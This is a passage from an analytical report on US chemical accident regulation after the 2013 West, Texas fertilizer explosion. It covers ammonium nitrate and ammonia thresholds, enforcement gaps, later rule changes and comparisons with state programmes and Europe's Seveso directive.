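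West broke several of these requirements. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the rule prohibited the layout and contents of the seed room beside the main FGAN bin. After the explosion, OSHA issued the company 24 citations. Nine were for serious violations of section (i), including poor ventilation and untreated wooden bins. The company settled and paid penalties without admitting fault.

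Full compliance might not have prevented the disaster. Treated wood still burns, and the rule required sprinklers only for more than 2,500 tons of bagged ammonium nitrate. West really was below this threshold, but the threshold was more than 80 times the amount that exploded, so the company had no need to cut its stock to avoid it. EHS Today's *GAO Calls for Expanded Federal Oversight of Ammonium Nitrate Facilities* quotes GAO's finding that OSHA had not significantly revised the rules since 1971. However, the board found no evidence that ammonium nitrate had ever detonated at an American site that complied with section (i). This is some reason to think that enforcement would have reduced the risk, though nobody knows how many sites complied.

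OSHA had last inspected the plant in 1985, before the company built some of the structures that stood there in 2013. It cited the company for problems with ammonia, respiratory protection and record-keeping. The board could not tell whether the inspectors had also checked the ammonium nitrate.

The board found only 19 inspections before West that had led to citations under section (i), all between 1974 and 1999. Ten involved businesses outside farming, mostly explosives firms, and the board classed the other nine as related to farm supplies. GAO counted only one earlier citation from an inspection of a fertilizer facility, perhaps because it used a narrower definition of a fertilizer facility or searched fewer years of records. Its one case seems to be a 1997 inspection in Florida that PBS's *Investigation reveals little oversight U.S. chemical plants* describes, which followed an employee's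 complaint. The board's list includes a fertilizer company in Orlando cited that year.

Citations only partly measure enforcement, because an inspector may visit a site and find nothing wrong. But OSHA's inspection programme for high-hazard workplaces did not target ammonium nitrate, and the agency lacked the data to do so, according to National Law Review's *GAO Government Accountability Office Recommends Federal Action Ammonium Nitrate*. GAO recommended that OSHA find a way to identify high-risk sites and inspect them.

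Many people in the fertilizer business did not know that the rule applied to them. Its title refers to explosives, and the part about fertilizer comes well into the text. In 1997 The Fertilizer Institute, the industry's main trade association, told EPA that the rule did not apply to a site with ammonium nitrate unless it also handled explosives or blasting agents. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board says this was wrong. The board found one reference to section (i) in the company's papers, in a safety data sheet that a supplier sent in 2012.

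This ignorance matters because the owners usually fixed problems when a regulator pointed them out. They refiled their risk management plan after EPA's citation, and they set up maintenance and inspection programmes for the ammonia after the state cited them for lacking an air permit. An OSHA inspector who knew the storage rule might well have got them to move the seed out of the building.

### Insurers, fire codes and zoning

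For a while at least, the company's insurers visited more often than OSHA did. Triangle Insurance surveyed the plant every year from 2006 to 2009. In 2007 its specialist found a corroded 440-volt wire running through the fertilizer building and made ten recommendations, four of them left over from the year before. By 2009 Triangle was reporting large amounts of exposed temporary wiring and no structured safety programme, and it declined to renew the policy.

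Triangle's surveyors still missed the main danger. They recorded the ammonium nitrate as a security concern, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that neither their surveys nor Triangle's manual for inspectors addressed its fire and explosion hazards. The next insurer, U.S. Fire, does not seem to have inspected the site. Its lawyer told the board that a $1 million liability policy did not call for much activity on site. Insured losses from the explosion came to about $230 million. Texas did not require fertilizer storage facilities to carry liability insurance, though it required at least $1.5 million of cover for an amusement ride.

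Texas also had no statewide fire code, and state law prevented most small rural counties from adopting one. McLennan County, where the plant stood, was allowed to adopt a code because of its location but had not. The national codes allowed wooden bins too, but they called for a fire-resistant barrier between ammonium nitrate and combustible materials.

The plant opened in 1962, surrounded mostly by fields. West adopted its first zoning rules in 1967, and the town kept growing towards the plant until a nursing home, schools and apartments stood within a few hundred yards. The fertilizer store was just outside the city limits, so the city had no power over it. The board found no federal, state or local rule that restricted how close such a store could be to homes or schools. A wider gap could have saved lives and spared many of the buildings, though zoning would not have prevented the fire.

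### Would covering the ammonia have exposed the danger?

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board suggested that PSM could have helped at West even though FGAN was not on its list. If the retail exemption had not applied, the company would have had to analyse the hazards of its ammonia process, including where the tanks stood relative to the rest of the site. The board thought this analysis would probably have drawn attention to the FGAN stored nearby. The company might then have learned that FGAN could detonate, and added safeguards.

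The first part is plausible. The tanks were close to a large wooden building, and a competent team asking what could damage them would have considered a fire there. PSM also requires the team to include people with relevant expertise.

It is much less certain that the PSM team would have recognized FGAN as an explosive hazard. The RMP review had covered the same tanks without listing even fire as a hazard. Triangle's surveyors had seen both the ammonia and the FGAN over four years, and outside safety consultants who visited the plant after 2004 never mentioned OSHA's storage rule in their reports. Even while the building was burning, the fire chief did not expect an explosion. A PSM team drawn from the same company and the same kinds of consultants could easily have missed the danger too.

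Even a team that understood the danger could have dealt with it without moving the FGAN. PSM would have required the company to control the risk to the ammonia process. Moving the ammonia tanks to the far side of the property might have been enough, and the wooden bins and the seed room would have stayed as they were. For PSM to help, the company would also have had to do the analysis properly, even though OSHA was unlikely to visit.

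So the company had to do a proper analysis, the team then had to recognize the explosion hazard, and the company had to respond by changing how it stored FGAN. If the chance of success was even at each step, the overall chance was one in eight. These odds are invented, and someone with more faith in PSM could reasonably choose higher ones. The board wrote only that the analysis "may have" led the company to explore the danger. An inspection under the 1971 storage rule would have been a more direct remedy, because the inspector would have checked the ammonium nitrate itself.

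## What changed after West, and what stayed outside the rules?

On 1 August 2013, less than four months after the explosion, President Obama signed Executive Order 13650 on chemical safety and security. Mondaq reports that the order directed EPA, OSHA and other agencies to develop options for improving how sites manage chemical risks, and then a plan to carry them out. The order did not add any chemical to the PSM or RMP lists or change the retail exemption. Only the agencies could make those changes, usually by publishing a proposal, taking comments and issuing a final rule.

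OSHA began that December by asking the public about possible changes to PSM. Its questions covered the retail exemption, reactive chemicals, the list of covered chemicals, and the atmospheric tanks that OSHA had stopped counting after the Meer case. A panel of small employers reviewed OSHA's ideas in 2016, and OSHA held a public meeting in 2022, but no proposed rule seems to have followed. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to bring RMP back into line with PSM, still treats the 1992 standard as the one in force.

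In 2016 the U.S. Chemical Safety Board asked OSHA either to put FGAN under PSM or to rewrite the 1971 storage rule to require safer buildings, including bins that do not burn. OSHA seems to have done neither, although it started a regional programme to inspect fertilizer sites that year.

### A memorandum and a lawsuit

OSHA tried to narrow the retail exemption more quickly with a memorandum of 22 July 2015, which withdrew the 50 percent test that had made West a retailer. The memorandum limited the exemption to businesses that the government's industry classification placed in retail trade. The classification puts farm suppliers like West under wholesale trade, even if they sell mainly to farmers. Fertilizer trade groups counted more than 3,800 sites storing ammonia that would have come under PSM, although neither the threshold nor the text of the standard had changed.

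Two of those groups, the Agricultural Retailers Association and The Fertilizer Institute, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to set the memorandum aside on procedural grounds. The OSH Act requires OSHA to publish a proposal and consider comments before it issues or changes a safety standard, and OSHA had done neither. OSHA argued that it was only interpreting the words "retail facilities", which an agency can generally do without asking for comments. The trade groups replied that a document imposing a whole safety programme on thousands of businesses was a new standard.

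In September 2016, the court agreed with the trade groups in *Agricultural Retailers Association v. Department of Labor*. It based its decision on the memorandum's basic purpose. A measure meant to correct a particular hazard at work is a standard, while one meant mainly to help OSHA detect violations or enforce existing duties is not. OSHA had narrowed the exemption because it thought large stocks of dangerous chemicals at these sites put workers at risk. The court therefore found that the memorandum was a standard and cancelled it because OSHA had skipped the required steps. The 50 percent test came back into use.

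The judges did not decide whether a depot with 34,000 pounds of ammonia is a retailer in any ordinary sense. OSHA could still narrow the exemption through a full rulemaking, but it would have to answer the industry's objections and show that the change was feasible. The agency had created the 50 percent test through letters and a directive, without a rulemaking. So it was much easier for OSHA to widen the exemption than to narrow it, partly because the businesses that benefited had no reason to sue.

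### The industry's objections

The trade groups also objected to the substance of the change, saying that OSHA had written PSM for manufacturers, which run complicated processes, while a farm supplier stores ammonia and transfers it to smaller tanks. The objection has some merit, because several of the fourteen elements, such as the safety review before a new unit starts up, are barely relevant at a depot with two tanks and a loading hose. But PSM's definition of a process includes storage and handling, and in 1992 OSHA had justified the retail exclusion by pointing to small packages, not to simple equipment. A lighter set of duties, like EPA's Program 2, might have suited farm suppliers better, but Congress had fixed the minimum contents of PSM, so OSHA had limited room to offer one.

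The industry also pointed out that the ammonia tanks at West survived. The board answered that a stronger explosion might have burst them, and its main argument for PSM at West was in any case about the FGAN nearby. The tanks' survival is a good reason to doubt that regulating the ammonia would have prevented this disaster. It is much weaker evidence that such tanks don't need a safety programme, because ammonia has killed people in many other accidents.

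Then there was the cost, which the industry put at more than $100 million. Divided among 3,800 sites, that is about $26,000 each, a serious expense for a small depot. The insured losses at West alone came to about $230 million. If $100 million were the whole cost, it would pay for itself in insured losses if it had a 43 per cent chance of preventing one disaster of that size:

100 ÷ 230 ≈ 0.43

Counting the fifteen deaths, or the smaller ammonia accidents that a programme might prevent, would lower that figure, and adding annual running costs to the $100 million would raise it. The industry's doubts about value for money were reasonable, since PSM might not have prevented the explosion at West even if it had applied. But those doubts depend heavily on how many ammonia accidents one expects PSM to prevent.

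### Ammonium nitrate and EPA's list

EPA amended RMP more than once after the executive order, but none of the amendments added FGAN. In January 2016, the board had recommended that EPA list FGAN "at an appropriate threshold quantity" and that sites base their estimates of harm to neighbours on how FGAN explodes. The board did not propose a number. The exact number might not have mattered much for dealers who receive FGAN by rail, because a 100-ton railcar like the one at West holds 200,000 pounds, ten times the highest threshold now on EPA's list.

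EPA did not propose to list FGAN, so it never had to rule on the industry's objection that a solid fertilizer cannot be accidentally released into the air.

EPA published its first amendments on 13 January 2017, a week before President Trump took office. They required independent audits in some circumstances, more coordination with local emergency services, and more information for the public. Paper, petroleum and chemical manufacturers also had to study safer technology. West, as a farm supplier, would not have had to do that study, but it would have had to coordinate with firefighters because it stored ammonia. According to CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2019), EPA told the board it planned no immediate action on FGAN.

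Even these amendments had little effect. EPA postponed the rule after receiving three petitions to reconsider it, according to the Office of Management and Budget's entry in the government's regulatory agenda. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit threw out the postponement in *Air Alliance Houston v. EPA*, but confirmed that EPA could still change the requirements. In December 2019 EPA rescinded most of the new accident prevention duties. The principal ones would have applied from 2021 or 2022, so they never took effect. One exception, according to Mondaq, was the duty to coordinate with local emergency services.

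By then the board had given up on its recommendation, voting on 29 March 2019 to close it as "Unacceptable Action/No Response Received". It planned instead to draft a petition under the RMP regulations asking EPA to add FGAN.

The board reversed itself four years later. In August 2022, under President Biden, EPA proposed another set of amendments and asked for comments on listing ammonium nitrate, which it called a priority chemical for a coming review of the list. In February 2023 it told the board that it intended to evaluate the idea in a future action. The board then reopened the recommendation and rated EPA's response acceptable, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). EPA earned this rating by studying the question and asking for comments. It had not promised to list FGAN or given a date for a decision.

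The final rule, EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2024), restored many of the 2017 requirements and again left FGAN off the list. In March 2025, after President Trump returned to office, EPA announced that it was reconsidering the rule, according to its *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026).

The resulting proposal appeared on 24 February 2026. National Law Review counts it as the fourth proposed change to RMP in ten years. It would rescind or modify most of what the 2024 rule added, and it does not address the list of substances. It would change the definition of a retail facility, but RMP uses that term in its exemption for flammable fuels, so the change would not affect a farm supplier's ammonia or FGAN.

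The proposal was not yet final by late September 2026. A 7 August note from the law firm Spencer Fane, *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), reported that the comment period had closed and that a final rule was expected later in the year. On 24 September, *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, from the environmental law group Earthjustice, still described the changes as proposed.

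### What the rollback would mean for small sites

EPA expects the 2026 proposal to save operators about $250 million a year, before subtracting some new costs. Most of the savings would come from dropping the safer technology requirements for refineries and chemical manufacturers. EPA estimates that 590 small public bodies would each save an average of only $215 a year over ten years. A small-town waterworks with slightly more chlorine than the RMP threshold would therefore still have almost as much reason to get below it if the proposal became final.

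EPA argues that it has no specific data showing that the newer requirements reduce accidents. It also cites a fall in accidents reportable under RMP, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, according to Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback Of Chemical Safety Requirements As Key Questions*. Most of the 2017 requirements never took effect, and the 2024 ones did not yet exist, so this 45 per cent fall happened largely under the older rules. That is fair evidence that accidents could fall without stricter rules. It can't show whether the new requirements would have reduced accidents further, and nobody could have collected data on duties that operators never had to carry out.

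Earthjustice, which opposes the rollback, emphasizes the total instead. It counts more than 2,800 incidents at RMP sites since 2004, with 113 deaths and 20,150 people injured, hospitalized or seeking immediate treatment. Neither set of figures is much help in assessing FGAN accidents, because a fire at a site that held only FGAN would not appear in RMP accident reports.

### The security programme lapses

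At the time of the explosion, CFATS was the only federal programme that required sites to report their ammonium nitrate to a national agency, and that requirement ended ten years later.

Congress had never made CFATS permanent, so it had to keep renewing it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted overwhelmingly for another extension, but one senator's objection blocked quick approval in the Senate. The programme's legal authority expired on 28 July. DHS could no longer require sites to report their chemicals, inspect high-risk sites or enforce their security plans. DHS has offered voluntary advice since then, and Congress does not seem to have restored the programme.

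For accident prevention, the main loss is information, because the DHS forms were one of the few sources on ammonium nitrate that covered the whole country. The old forms still exist, but a dealer who started storing FGAN in 2024 did not have to file one. An agency would now have to build a current national list largely from the inventory reports that sites send to states and local planners.

### Texas and the industry's own audits

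Texas regulated ammonium nitrate storage directly through House Bill 942, which took effect in 2015. The law requires operators to keep the fertilizer at least 30 feet from combustible materials and lets fire marshals enter and inspect storage sites. It also moved the state's chemical inventory reports to its environmental agency.

The 30-foot rule addresses one of the most obvious faults at West, the room full of seed beside the main FGAN bin. Giving fire marshals access may matter even more, because the West owners usually fixed a problem once an official pointed it out. But the law did not require sprinklers, make existing sites replace wooden bins, set a minimum distance between fertilizer storage and schools, or create a statewide fire code. A site like West could comply and still keep tons of FGAN in a wooden building near homes.

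The fertilizer industry took a voluntary approach. In 2014 the two trade groups that later sued OSHA helped set up ResponsibleAg, a non-profit that arranges safety audits of farm suppliers. Trained auditors check whether a site meets the federal rules that already apply to it, and the operator must correct any faults to be certified.

Voluntary audits address one of the problems at West quite well, since an auditor with a checklist can tell dealers that OSHA's storage rule applies to them. The audits are less useful where the rules have gaps. A site can pass without a risk management plan for FGAN, because no federal rule requires one. The operators who volunteer are also probably more careful than those who don't, so we could not infer much about other sites from a good record among certified ones.

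### Winston-Salem, January 2022

On the evening of 31 January 2022, a fire broke out at the Winston Weaver Company's fertilizer plant in Winston-Salem, North Carolina. The plant held about 500 tons of ammonium nitrate, with about 100 more in a railcar beside it. Firefighters fought the fire for roughly an hour and a half, then withdrew because they feared an explosion. The city asked about 6,500 people within a mile of the plant to leave, more than twice the population of West. Most of them stayed away for about three days while the fire burned down. The ammonium nitrate did not detonate, and nobody died.

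Together the plant and the railcar held about 20 times the 30 tons that exploded at West. If all of it had detonated with the same force per ton, any given blast pressure would have reached about 2.7 times as far, because blast distance grows with the cube root of the amount that explodes. The pressure that struck the West intermediate school, 168 metres from the explosion, would have reached about 455 metres. This is a pessimistic case, since much of the stock at West did not detonate.

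Neither PSM nor RMP has a threshold for ammonium nitrate, so Winston Weaver could not have been avoiding one. The retail exemption doesn't explain why the company's ammonium nitrate was outside PSM either, because the company made fertilizer. The table compares the rules for a stock the size of Winston Weaver's at the time of the fire with those in October 2026.

| Rule | January 2022 | October 2026 |
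|---|---|---|
| PSM | Not listed | Not listed |
| RMP | Not listed | Not listed |
| OSHA storage rule | Applies above 1,000 pounds | Applies above 1,000 pounds |
| Inventory reports to state and local planners | Required | Required |
| CFATS report to DHS | Required above 2,000 pounds | No requirement in force since July 2023 |

A similar plant today would therefore still be outside both main accident prevention rules, and would have one fewer federal reporting duty than Winston Weaver had. The OSHA storage rule would apply through North Carolina's OSHA-approved programme, but a stock of 600 tons is far below the level at which it requires sprinklers. The Winston Weaver plant dated from 1939, and press reports at the time said later fire codes had not required its owners to install sprinklers.

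The emergency response in Winston-Salem was very different from the one at West. Officials knew how much ammonium nitrate was on site and publicly compared it with the amount at West. They moved firefighters and residents away before they knew whether it would explode.

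## What rules reach a site that stays below the limit?

A cold store with 9,900 pounds of ammonia is outside PSM and RMP, but two federal laws, the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) and the Clean Air Act, each still give it a general duty to prevent serious harm. It also has to report its ammonia to local emergency services every year. Some states run prevention programmes that start at lower weights. If these rules required much the same safety work as PSM and RMP, and were enforced, an operator would gain little by staying under 10,000 pounds.

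### Two general duties

The OSH Act's general duty clause requires employers to keep workplaces "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. OSHA uses it only where no standard covers the hazard. According to Lundell's *Identifying Hazards Using Appropriate Assessment Techniques*, OSHA must then prove that the firm's own employees were exposed to the hazard, that the hazard was recognized, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that the firm had a feasible way to correct it. If a corroded ammonia pipe ran above a packing line, the clause could protect the firm's workers on that line but not a family living behind the building, because it covers only employees.

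The Clean Air Act's general duty clause has no minimum quantity, so it covers sites that stay below the limit. It applies to any fixed site that produces, processes, handles or stores a chemical on EPA's RMP list or another extremely hazardous substance. The owner has to identify the hazards of an accidental release using appropriate methods, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release. To prove a violation, EPA only has to show that the site handled the substance and that the owner failed in one of these duties.

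To show such a failure, EPA often compares the site with the industry's own standards. It did this after inspecting four related cold-storage warehouses in Lakeville, Massachusetts, whose ammonia systems held 5,000 to 9,000 pounds. According to a copy of EPA's case database published by AI Analytics, the agency found that the owners had not used recognized methods to identify hazards, contrary to industry standards for systems of that size. An owner can therefore violate the clause without any ammonia escaping.

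Even so, both clauses are easiest to use after an accident. Sites below the threshold file no risk management plan, so an agency may not know a site exists until something goes wrong there. The clauses also lack a detailed checklist, so inspectors must work out what a careful operator would have done and show that the site's operator fell short. A release supplies much of the evidence for this. Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Stavis Seafoods, Inc* records that, after a worker died at the company's South Boston plant in 2016, Stavis agreed to a $700,000 penalty for violating the Clean Air Act clause and failing to make required reports.

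Cases that start with an inspection can take a long time. In June, EPA (2024) announced a settlement with a seafood processor in Gloucester, Massachusetts, which agreed to a $25,000 penalty and two environmental projects. The processor's site is apparently the one described in SAFTENG's *EPA RMP GDC citations @ seafood processing and cold storage facility*. EPA had inspected that site 21 months before the announcement. It had two ammonia systems, of 1,543 and 7,075 pounds, which even combined were almost 1,400 pounds below the RMP threshold.

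Penalties can be much larger even when no one dies. SAFTENG's *EPA RMP GDC citations @ refrigerated warehouse and storage facilities* gives a figure of $179,000 for a case at a warehouse with 8,285 pounds of ammonia. Some of the violations were more than a year old, so EPA needed the Justice Department's agreement to settle the case administratively. EPA has continued to bring such cases. Dabo (2026), in *EPA settles chemical safety case involving packaging company*, reported a settlement over ammonia at a Smithfield meat plant in Springfield, Massachusetts.

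### Letters to small ammonia systems

EPA's New England office had used the clause against several small sites. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies, but the detailed cases that followed overwhelmed them, according to *General Duty Clause Pilot*, a presentation by Bowen of that office. The office also thought owners would probably make their systems safer once they understood the hazards. In 2018 it began a pilot that relied on letters instead of inspections for refrigeration systems holding 1,000 to 10,000 pounds of ammonia. EPA's Pacific Northwest office, which covers Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Alaska, later adopted nearly the same scheme.

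EPA announces the initiative in advance so that owners can fix any problems before it writes to them. It then sends letters to selected sites that it has reason to think may be breaking the rule, asking whether they use ammonia for refrigeration, how much they have, whether and when anyone has reviewed the hazards, and whether they have had significant releases in the past five years. A company that has already done the review has nothing more to do under the initiative.

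If a company has not done a review, EPA tells it that it has violated the first duty in the Clean Air Act clause. Unless the site has had a significant release, EPA offers to settle for a reduced penalty, which was $5,000 in New England. To settle, the company must carry out a review with expert help, meet local emergency responders and file any missing inventory reports. The Pacific Northwest fact sheet, which SAFTENG reposted, lists the same conditions but does not specify a penalty.

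According to Bowen's presentation, a company's hazard review has to consider how ammonia could escape, which safeguards would prevent it, and what would happen if those safeguards failed. It also has to consider human error and the position of the equipment on the site. A maintenance checklist does not count as a hazard review, but for a small system, a team can do the review with a standard checklist and "what if" questions, such as what would happen if a forklift hit a pipe.

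The published results come from EPA's New England office, which had written to 50 companies and settled with seven by July 2020 (EPA, 2020). All 50 reported that they had done a review, but 34 had complied only after EPA began its outreach. Those 34 include the seven that settled, so the other 27 paid no penalty. At $5,000 each, the seven penalties would have totaled $35,000, much less than EPA obtained from some single sites after a full inspection.

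Bowen later reported that the office had written to 67 sites and that all of them had completed a review, 72 per cent (about 48 sites) because of the pilot. The office also planned to write to about 40 more sites in early 2021.

This is good evidence that a letter and a modest penalty can get owners to do a hazard review. It is weaker evidence about how many small sites lack a review, because EPA chose sites it suspected of breaking the rule. The companies also reported their own compliance. EPA planned to inspect a few sites to check whether the initiative had worked, but it does not seem to have published the results.

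The results also cover only the first of the three duties. A review might identify a corroded pipe that the company then leaves in place, or it might miss the main hazard, as the reviews at West did. To find out whether the letters reduced danger, EPA would have to compare the equipment's condition before and after the reviews, or track releases over many years.

Less information is available for the Pacific Northwest. EPA does not seem to have published a count of its letters or reviews there, and its penalty lists do not show which cases belong to the initiative. Among the region's 2024 cases, EPA (2025) lists penalties of $5,000 each for two ice rinks in Washington, the Bremerton Ice Center and the Kraken Community Iceplex. EPA brought both cases under the law on chemical inventory reports rather than the general duty clause. Five other organizations on the list, including an airport and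 an aircraft repair firm, paid the same amount under the same law, so the size of the penalty is not evidence that the rinks' cases were part of the initiative.

A $5,000 penalty is probably much cheaper than running a full PSM programme every year, so an operator with 9,900 pounds of ammonia still has a reason to stay below the threshold, even if EPA is likely to send a letter. But the letters slightly reduce the difference in obligations between holding 9,900 pounds and holding 10,000, because operators on both sides of the threshold have to do some form of hazard analysis.

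### The industry's own rules for small systems

The International Institute of Ammonia Refrigeration (IIAR), an industry body, publishes guidelines that make the general duty clauses easier to follow by filling in much of the detail. Lundell, its director of standards and safety, describes three sets. The fullest follows PSM and RMP and is for systems with at least 10,000 pounds of ammonia. A simpler management programme covers systems between 500 and 10,000 pounds, and a separate set covers systems under 500 pounds.

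Lundell advises owners to review the hazards of every system, whatever its size. For systems between 500 and 10,000 pounds, he considers a hazard review the minimum. For those at 500 pounds or less, a safety review or an environmental safety evaluation may be enough. The work increases in steps with system size, so a firm that follows the guidelines never goes from doing nothing to all fourteen elements of PSM.

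IIAR cannot fine anyone, but EPA can use industry standards as evidence of what a careful operator would have done, as it did at Lakeville. A guideline that an operator could otherwise ignore may therefore become part of a legal case. EPA has also written its own short list of precautions and reviewed it with IIAR. According to EPA's *Ammonia Refrigeration List of Key Safety Measures* (2018), these precautions should be in place whatever the system's age or size. EPA chose items that are easy to verify, so they are more useful to an inspector than a broad instruction to operate safely. It updated the list in January 2025.

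The duty applies at every weight, but the approach depends on owners knowing about the duty and the standards. Lundell, who thought most IIAR members already had a hazard analysis, asked contractors to tell their smaller customers about the duty. The owner of an ice rink with one maintenance worker may never have heard of IIAR. EPA's *Compliance Assurance and Enforcement Focus* (2019), the fact sheet for the New England pilot, noted that the owners of some of the most dangerous sites EPA had inspected did not know about the hazards.

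### Telling the fire department

The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires an operator with at least 500 pounds of ammonia to send a Tier II form by 1 March each year to the state emergency response commission, the local emergency planning committee and the fire department.

The form can save lives during a fire, because responders need to know what is in the building before they go in or decide whom to evacuate. It does not make a fire less likely. An operator who accurately reports 9,900 pounds of ammonia in a badly corroded system complies fully with the reporting requirement. The Act also requires emergency planning and notice of certain releases, but it does not require the operator to replace the corroded pipes.

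Operators also have an incentive to stay below 500 pounds, but it is much weaker. An operator who crosses that line has to fill in a form and take part in local planning, which usually costs far less than running a prevention programme. Few owners would redesign a refrigeration system to avoid those duties. The incentive to avoid a limit depends on how much extra work starts there, so a reporting rule can start at a low weight without giving many operators a reason to dodge it.

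Some operators still fail to report, and the penalty can be higher than for a missing hazard review. Good Fruit Grower's *EPA settles chemical accident prevention planning violations* describes settlements over inventory reports at eight ammonia cold stores in Washington's Yakima Valley. One company, Stadelman Fruit, agreed to pay $238,875 for four sites, or nearly $60,000 each. In the second quarter of 2025, Boise Cold Storage in Idaho paid $74,500 under the same Act, according to EPA (2025). The reporting duty applies both above and below the RMP threshold, so these sites may have been on either side of it.

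How useful the reports are also depends on the people who receive them. In Chemical Processing's *EPA and OSHA Risk Assessments Favor Certain Industries*, the consultant David Russell wrote that many counties had stopped funding their emergency planning committees or had never staffed them properly. It is an opinion piece and gives no count of such counties, but the emergency plan left out the West fertilizer plant even though the company had filed.

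Local officials can sometimes prompt federal enforcement as well as prepare for accidents. The fire department in Middlefield, Connecticut, and the state emergency response commission asked EPA to inspect Powder Ridge, an outdoor sports park that used ammonia to make ice. The inspection led to an order under the general duty clause in April 2024, according to AI Analytics' *Powder Ridge*. A fire chief who reads the inventory reports and visits the sites can give EPA some of the information it lacks about small operators.

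### Lower limits in California and New Jersey

A state can also extend detailed prevention rules to smaller sites by setting a lower threshold. California's Accidental Release Prevention Program covers ammonia above 500 pounds, a twentieth of the federal threshold. New Jersey's Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act, passed in 1986, sets the threshold at roughly 5,000 pounds. A cold store with 9,900 pounds would be covered in either state, but one with 4,900 pounds would be covered only in California.

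In California, an operator with 10,100 pounds of ammonia would gain much less by removing 200 pounds than in a state that has only the federal rules, because the site would leave PSM and RMP but stay in the state programme. To leave the state programme too, the operator would have to remove at least 9,600 pounds, or about 95 per cent of the ammonia. A cut that large would probably make the site safer even if its safety programme lapsed.

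The lower state limit also gives firms an incentive to stay just below it, but at sites that can do less damage. A firm might design a system with 490 pounds of ammonia instead of 520, a reduction of about 6 per cent, and escape the state programme. The reduction would benefit neighbours little, for the same reasons as at the 10,000-pound limit, but the site could release only about a twentieth as much ammonia in an accident as one just below that limit.

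The main cost is the number of sites. EPA's New England office estimated that about 80 per cent of the region's ammonia refrigeration sites had less than 10,000 pounds, which means four small sites for every large one. EPA (2020) counted 2,738 ammonia systems under PSM or RMP in the food, drink and warehousing industries nationwide. If New England's ratio held across the country, there would be about 11,000 smaller ones:

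2,738 × 4 = 10,952

That is nearly as many as all the sites now in RMP. The estimate is rough, because New England may have more small systems than other regions, and some of them would hold less than 500 pounds, too little to be covered under a limit like California's. Still, a national threshold of 500 or 1,000 pounds could give inspectors thousands more sites to visit. Without more staff, they would have to visit each site less often, including the large ones where an accident could do the most harm.

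California divides this work among local agencies, which can relax the state requirements for a smaller site if they judge a serious accident unlikely. This saves effort at low-risk sites, but two towns may treat similar cold stores differently. EPA's pilot takes a similar but lighter approach. By concentrating on systems above 1,000 pounds, the agency in effect set a lower threshold for one of the duties without changing the RMP rule.

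### Europe's two tiers and its sum

The European Union regulates large stocks of dangerous chemicals through the Seveso III Directive of 2012, named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The directive sets two thresholds for each substance. At the lower one, the operator must notify the authorities and adopt and carry out a written policy for preventing major accidents. At the upper one, the operator must also prepare a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. Authorities normally inspect upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years, unless they set a different schedule based on risk.

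Because the duties are divided this way, an operator takes on only part of the programme at each threshold. But the directive then has two limits that operators may want to avoid crossing, and a site with 190 tonnes of ammonia has a reason to stay below 200.

These are the weights at which the different rules begin to apply to ammonia. A tonne is about 2,205 pounds.

| Rule | Ammonia threshold (pounds) | What begins there |
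|---|---|---|
| General duty clauses | None | Broad duty to prevent serious harm |
| Right-to-know inventory report | 500 | Annual report to state and local responders |
| California programme | 500 | State accident prevention duties |
| New Jersey programme | About 5,000 | State accident prevention duties |
| PSM and RMP | 10,000 | Full federal prevention programmes |
| Seveso lower tier | 110,000 (50 tonnes) | Notification and accident prevention policy |
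| Seveso upper tier | 441,000 (200 tonnes) | Safety report and emergency plan |

Europe's system is therefore more gradual than the American one but starts at a much higher weight. A cold store with 100,000 pounds of ammonia would need PSM and RMP programmes in the United States but would fall outside Seveso in Europe. National safety laws and the employer's general duties to protect workers would still apply.

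Seveso also has a way to deal with sites that hold several chemicals, each in an amount just below its threshold. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds the fractions. The site is covered if

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

where q is the quantity on site and Q is the threshold for that substance. The operator does this separately for dangers to health, physical dangers such as fire and explosion, and dangers to the environment, and repeats it for the upper tier.

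To see the effect, take an American site with 6,000 pounds of ammonia and 900 pounds of chlorine. Each is at 60 per cent of its PSM threshold. PSM looks at the two separately, so it does not apply. If OSHA used the European formula with its existing thresholds, the result would be

6,000/10,000 + 900/1,500 = 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

and the site would be covered. The actual Seveso thresholds are far higher, at 50 tonnes for ammonia and 10 for chlorine, so the same site in Europe would score only about 0.1. A European site would need 30 tonnes of ammonia and 6 tonnes of chlorine to reach 1.2, and those amounts would be well over the PSM thresholds.

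European and US rules can treat the same flammable liquids differently. Suppose a depot stores 300 tonnes of methanol and 3,000 tonnes of ethanol in ordinary atmospheric tanks. The lower-tier Seveso thresholds are 500 tonnes for methanol and 5,000 tonnes for a flammable liquid such as ethanol under normal storage conditions. The depot holds 60 per cent of each threshold, and the two fractions add up to 1.2, which brings it into the lower tier. In the United States, PSM would exempt both liquids because they are stored in atmospheric tanks, and RMP would not apply because EPA lists neither of them.

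Seveso counts the chemicals across the whole establishment, not in each process. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by dividing the stock between distant buildings, which PSM often allows. But the operator can leave out a quantity of up to 2 per cent of the threshold if it is located where it could not start a major accident elsewhere on the site.

Adding the fractions makes more work for the operator and the inspector, because both have to classify every dangerous substance on site and update the total as stocks change. An operator can also still stay outside the directive by managing stock to keep the total at 0.98. Adding the fractions makes no difference at sites with only one dangerous chemical, which include most ammonia cold stores. Such a site at 98 per cent of the ammonia threshold scores 0.98 and stays outside the directive.

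The West plant shows how much depends on the thresholds themselves. Its 34,000 pounds of ammonia, about 15.4 tonnes, would have been 31 per cent of Seveso's lower threshold. The directive covers ammonium nitrate fertilizer from 1,250 tonnes if it passes a test of resistance to detonation. At the board's highest estimate of 60 tons, or about 54 tonnes, the stock in the building would have added 4 per cent:

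15.4/50 + 54/1,250 ≈ 0.35

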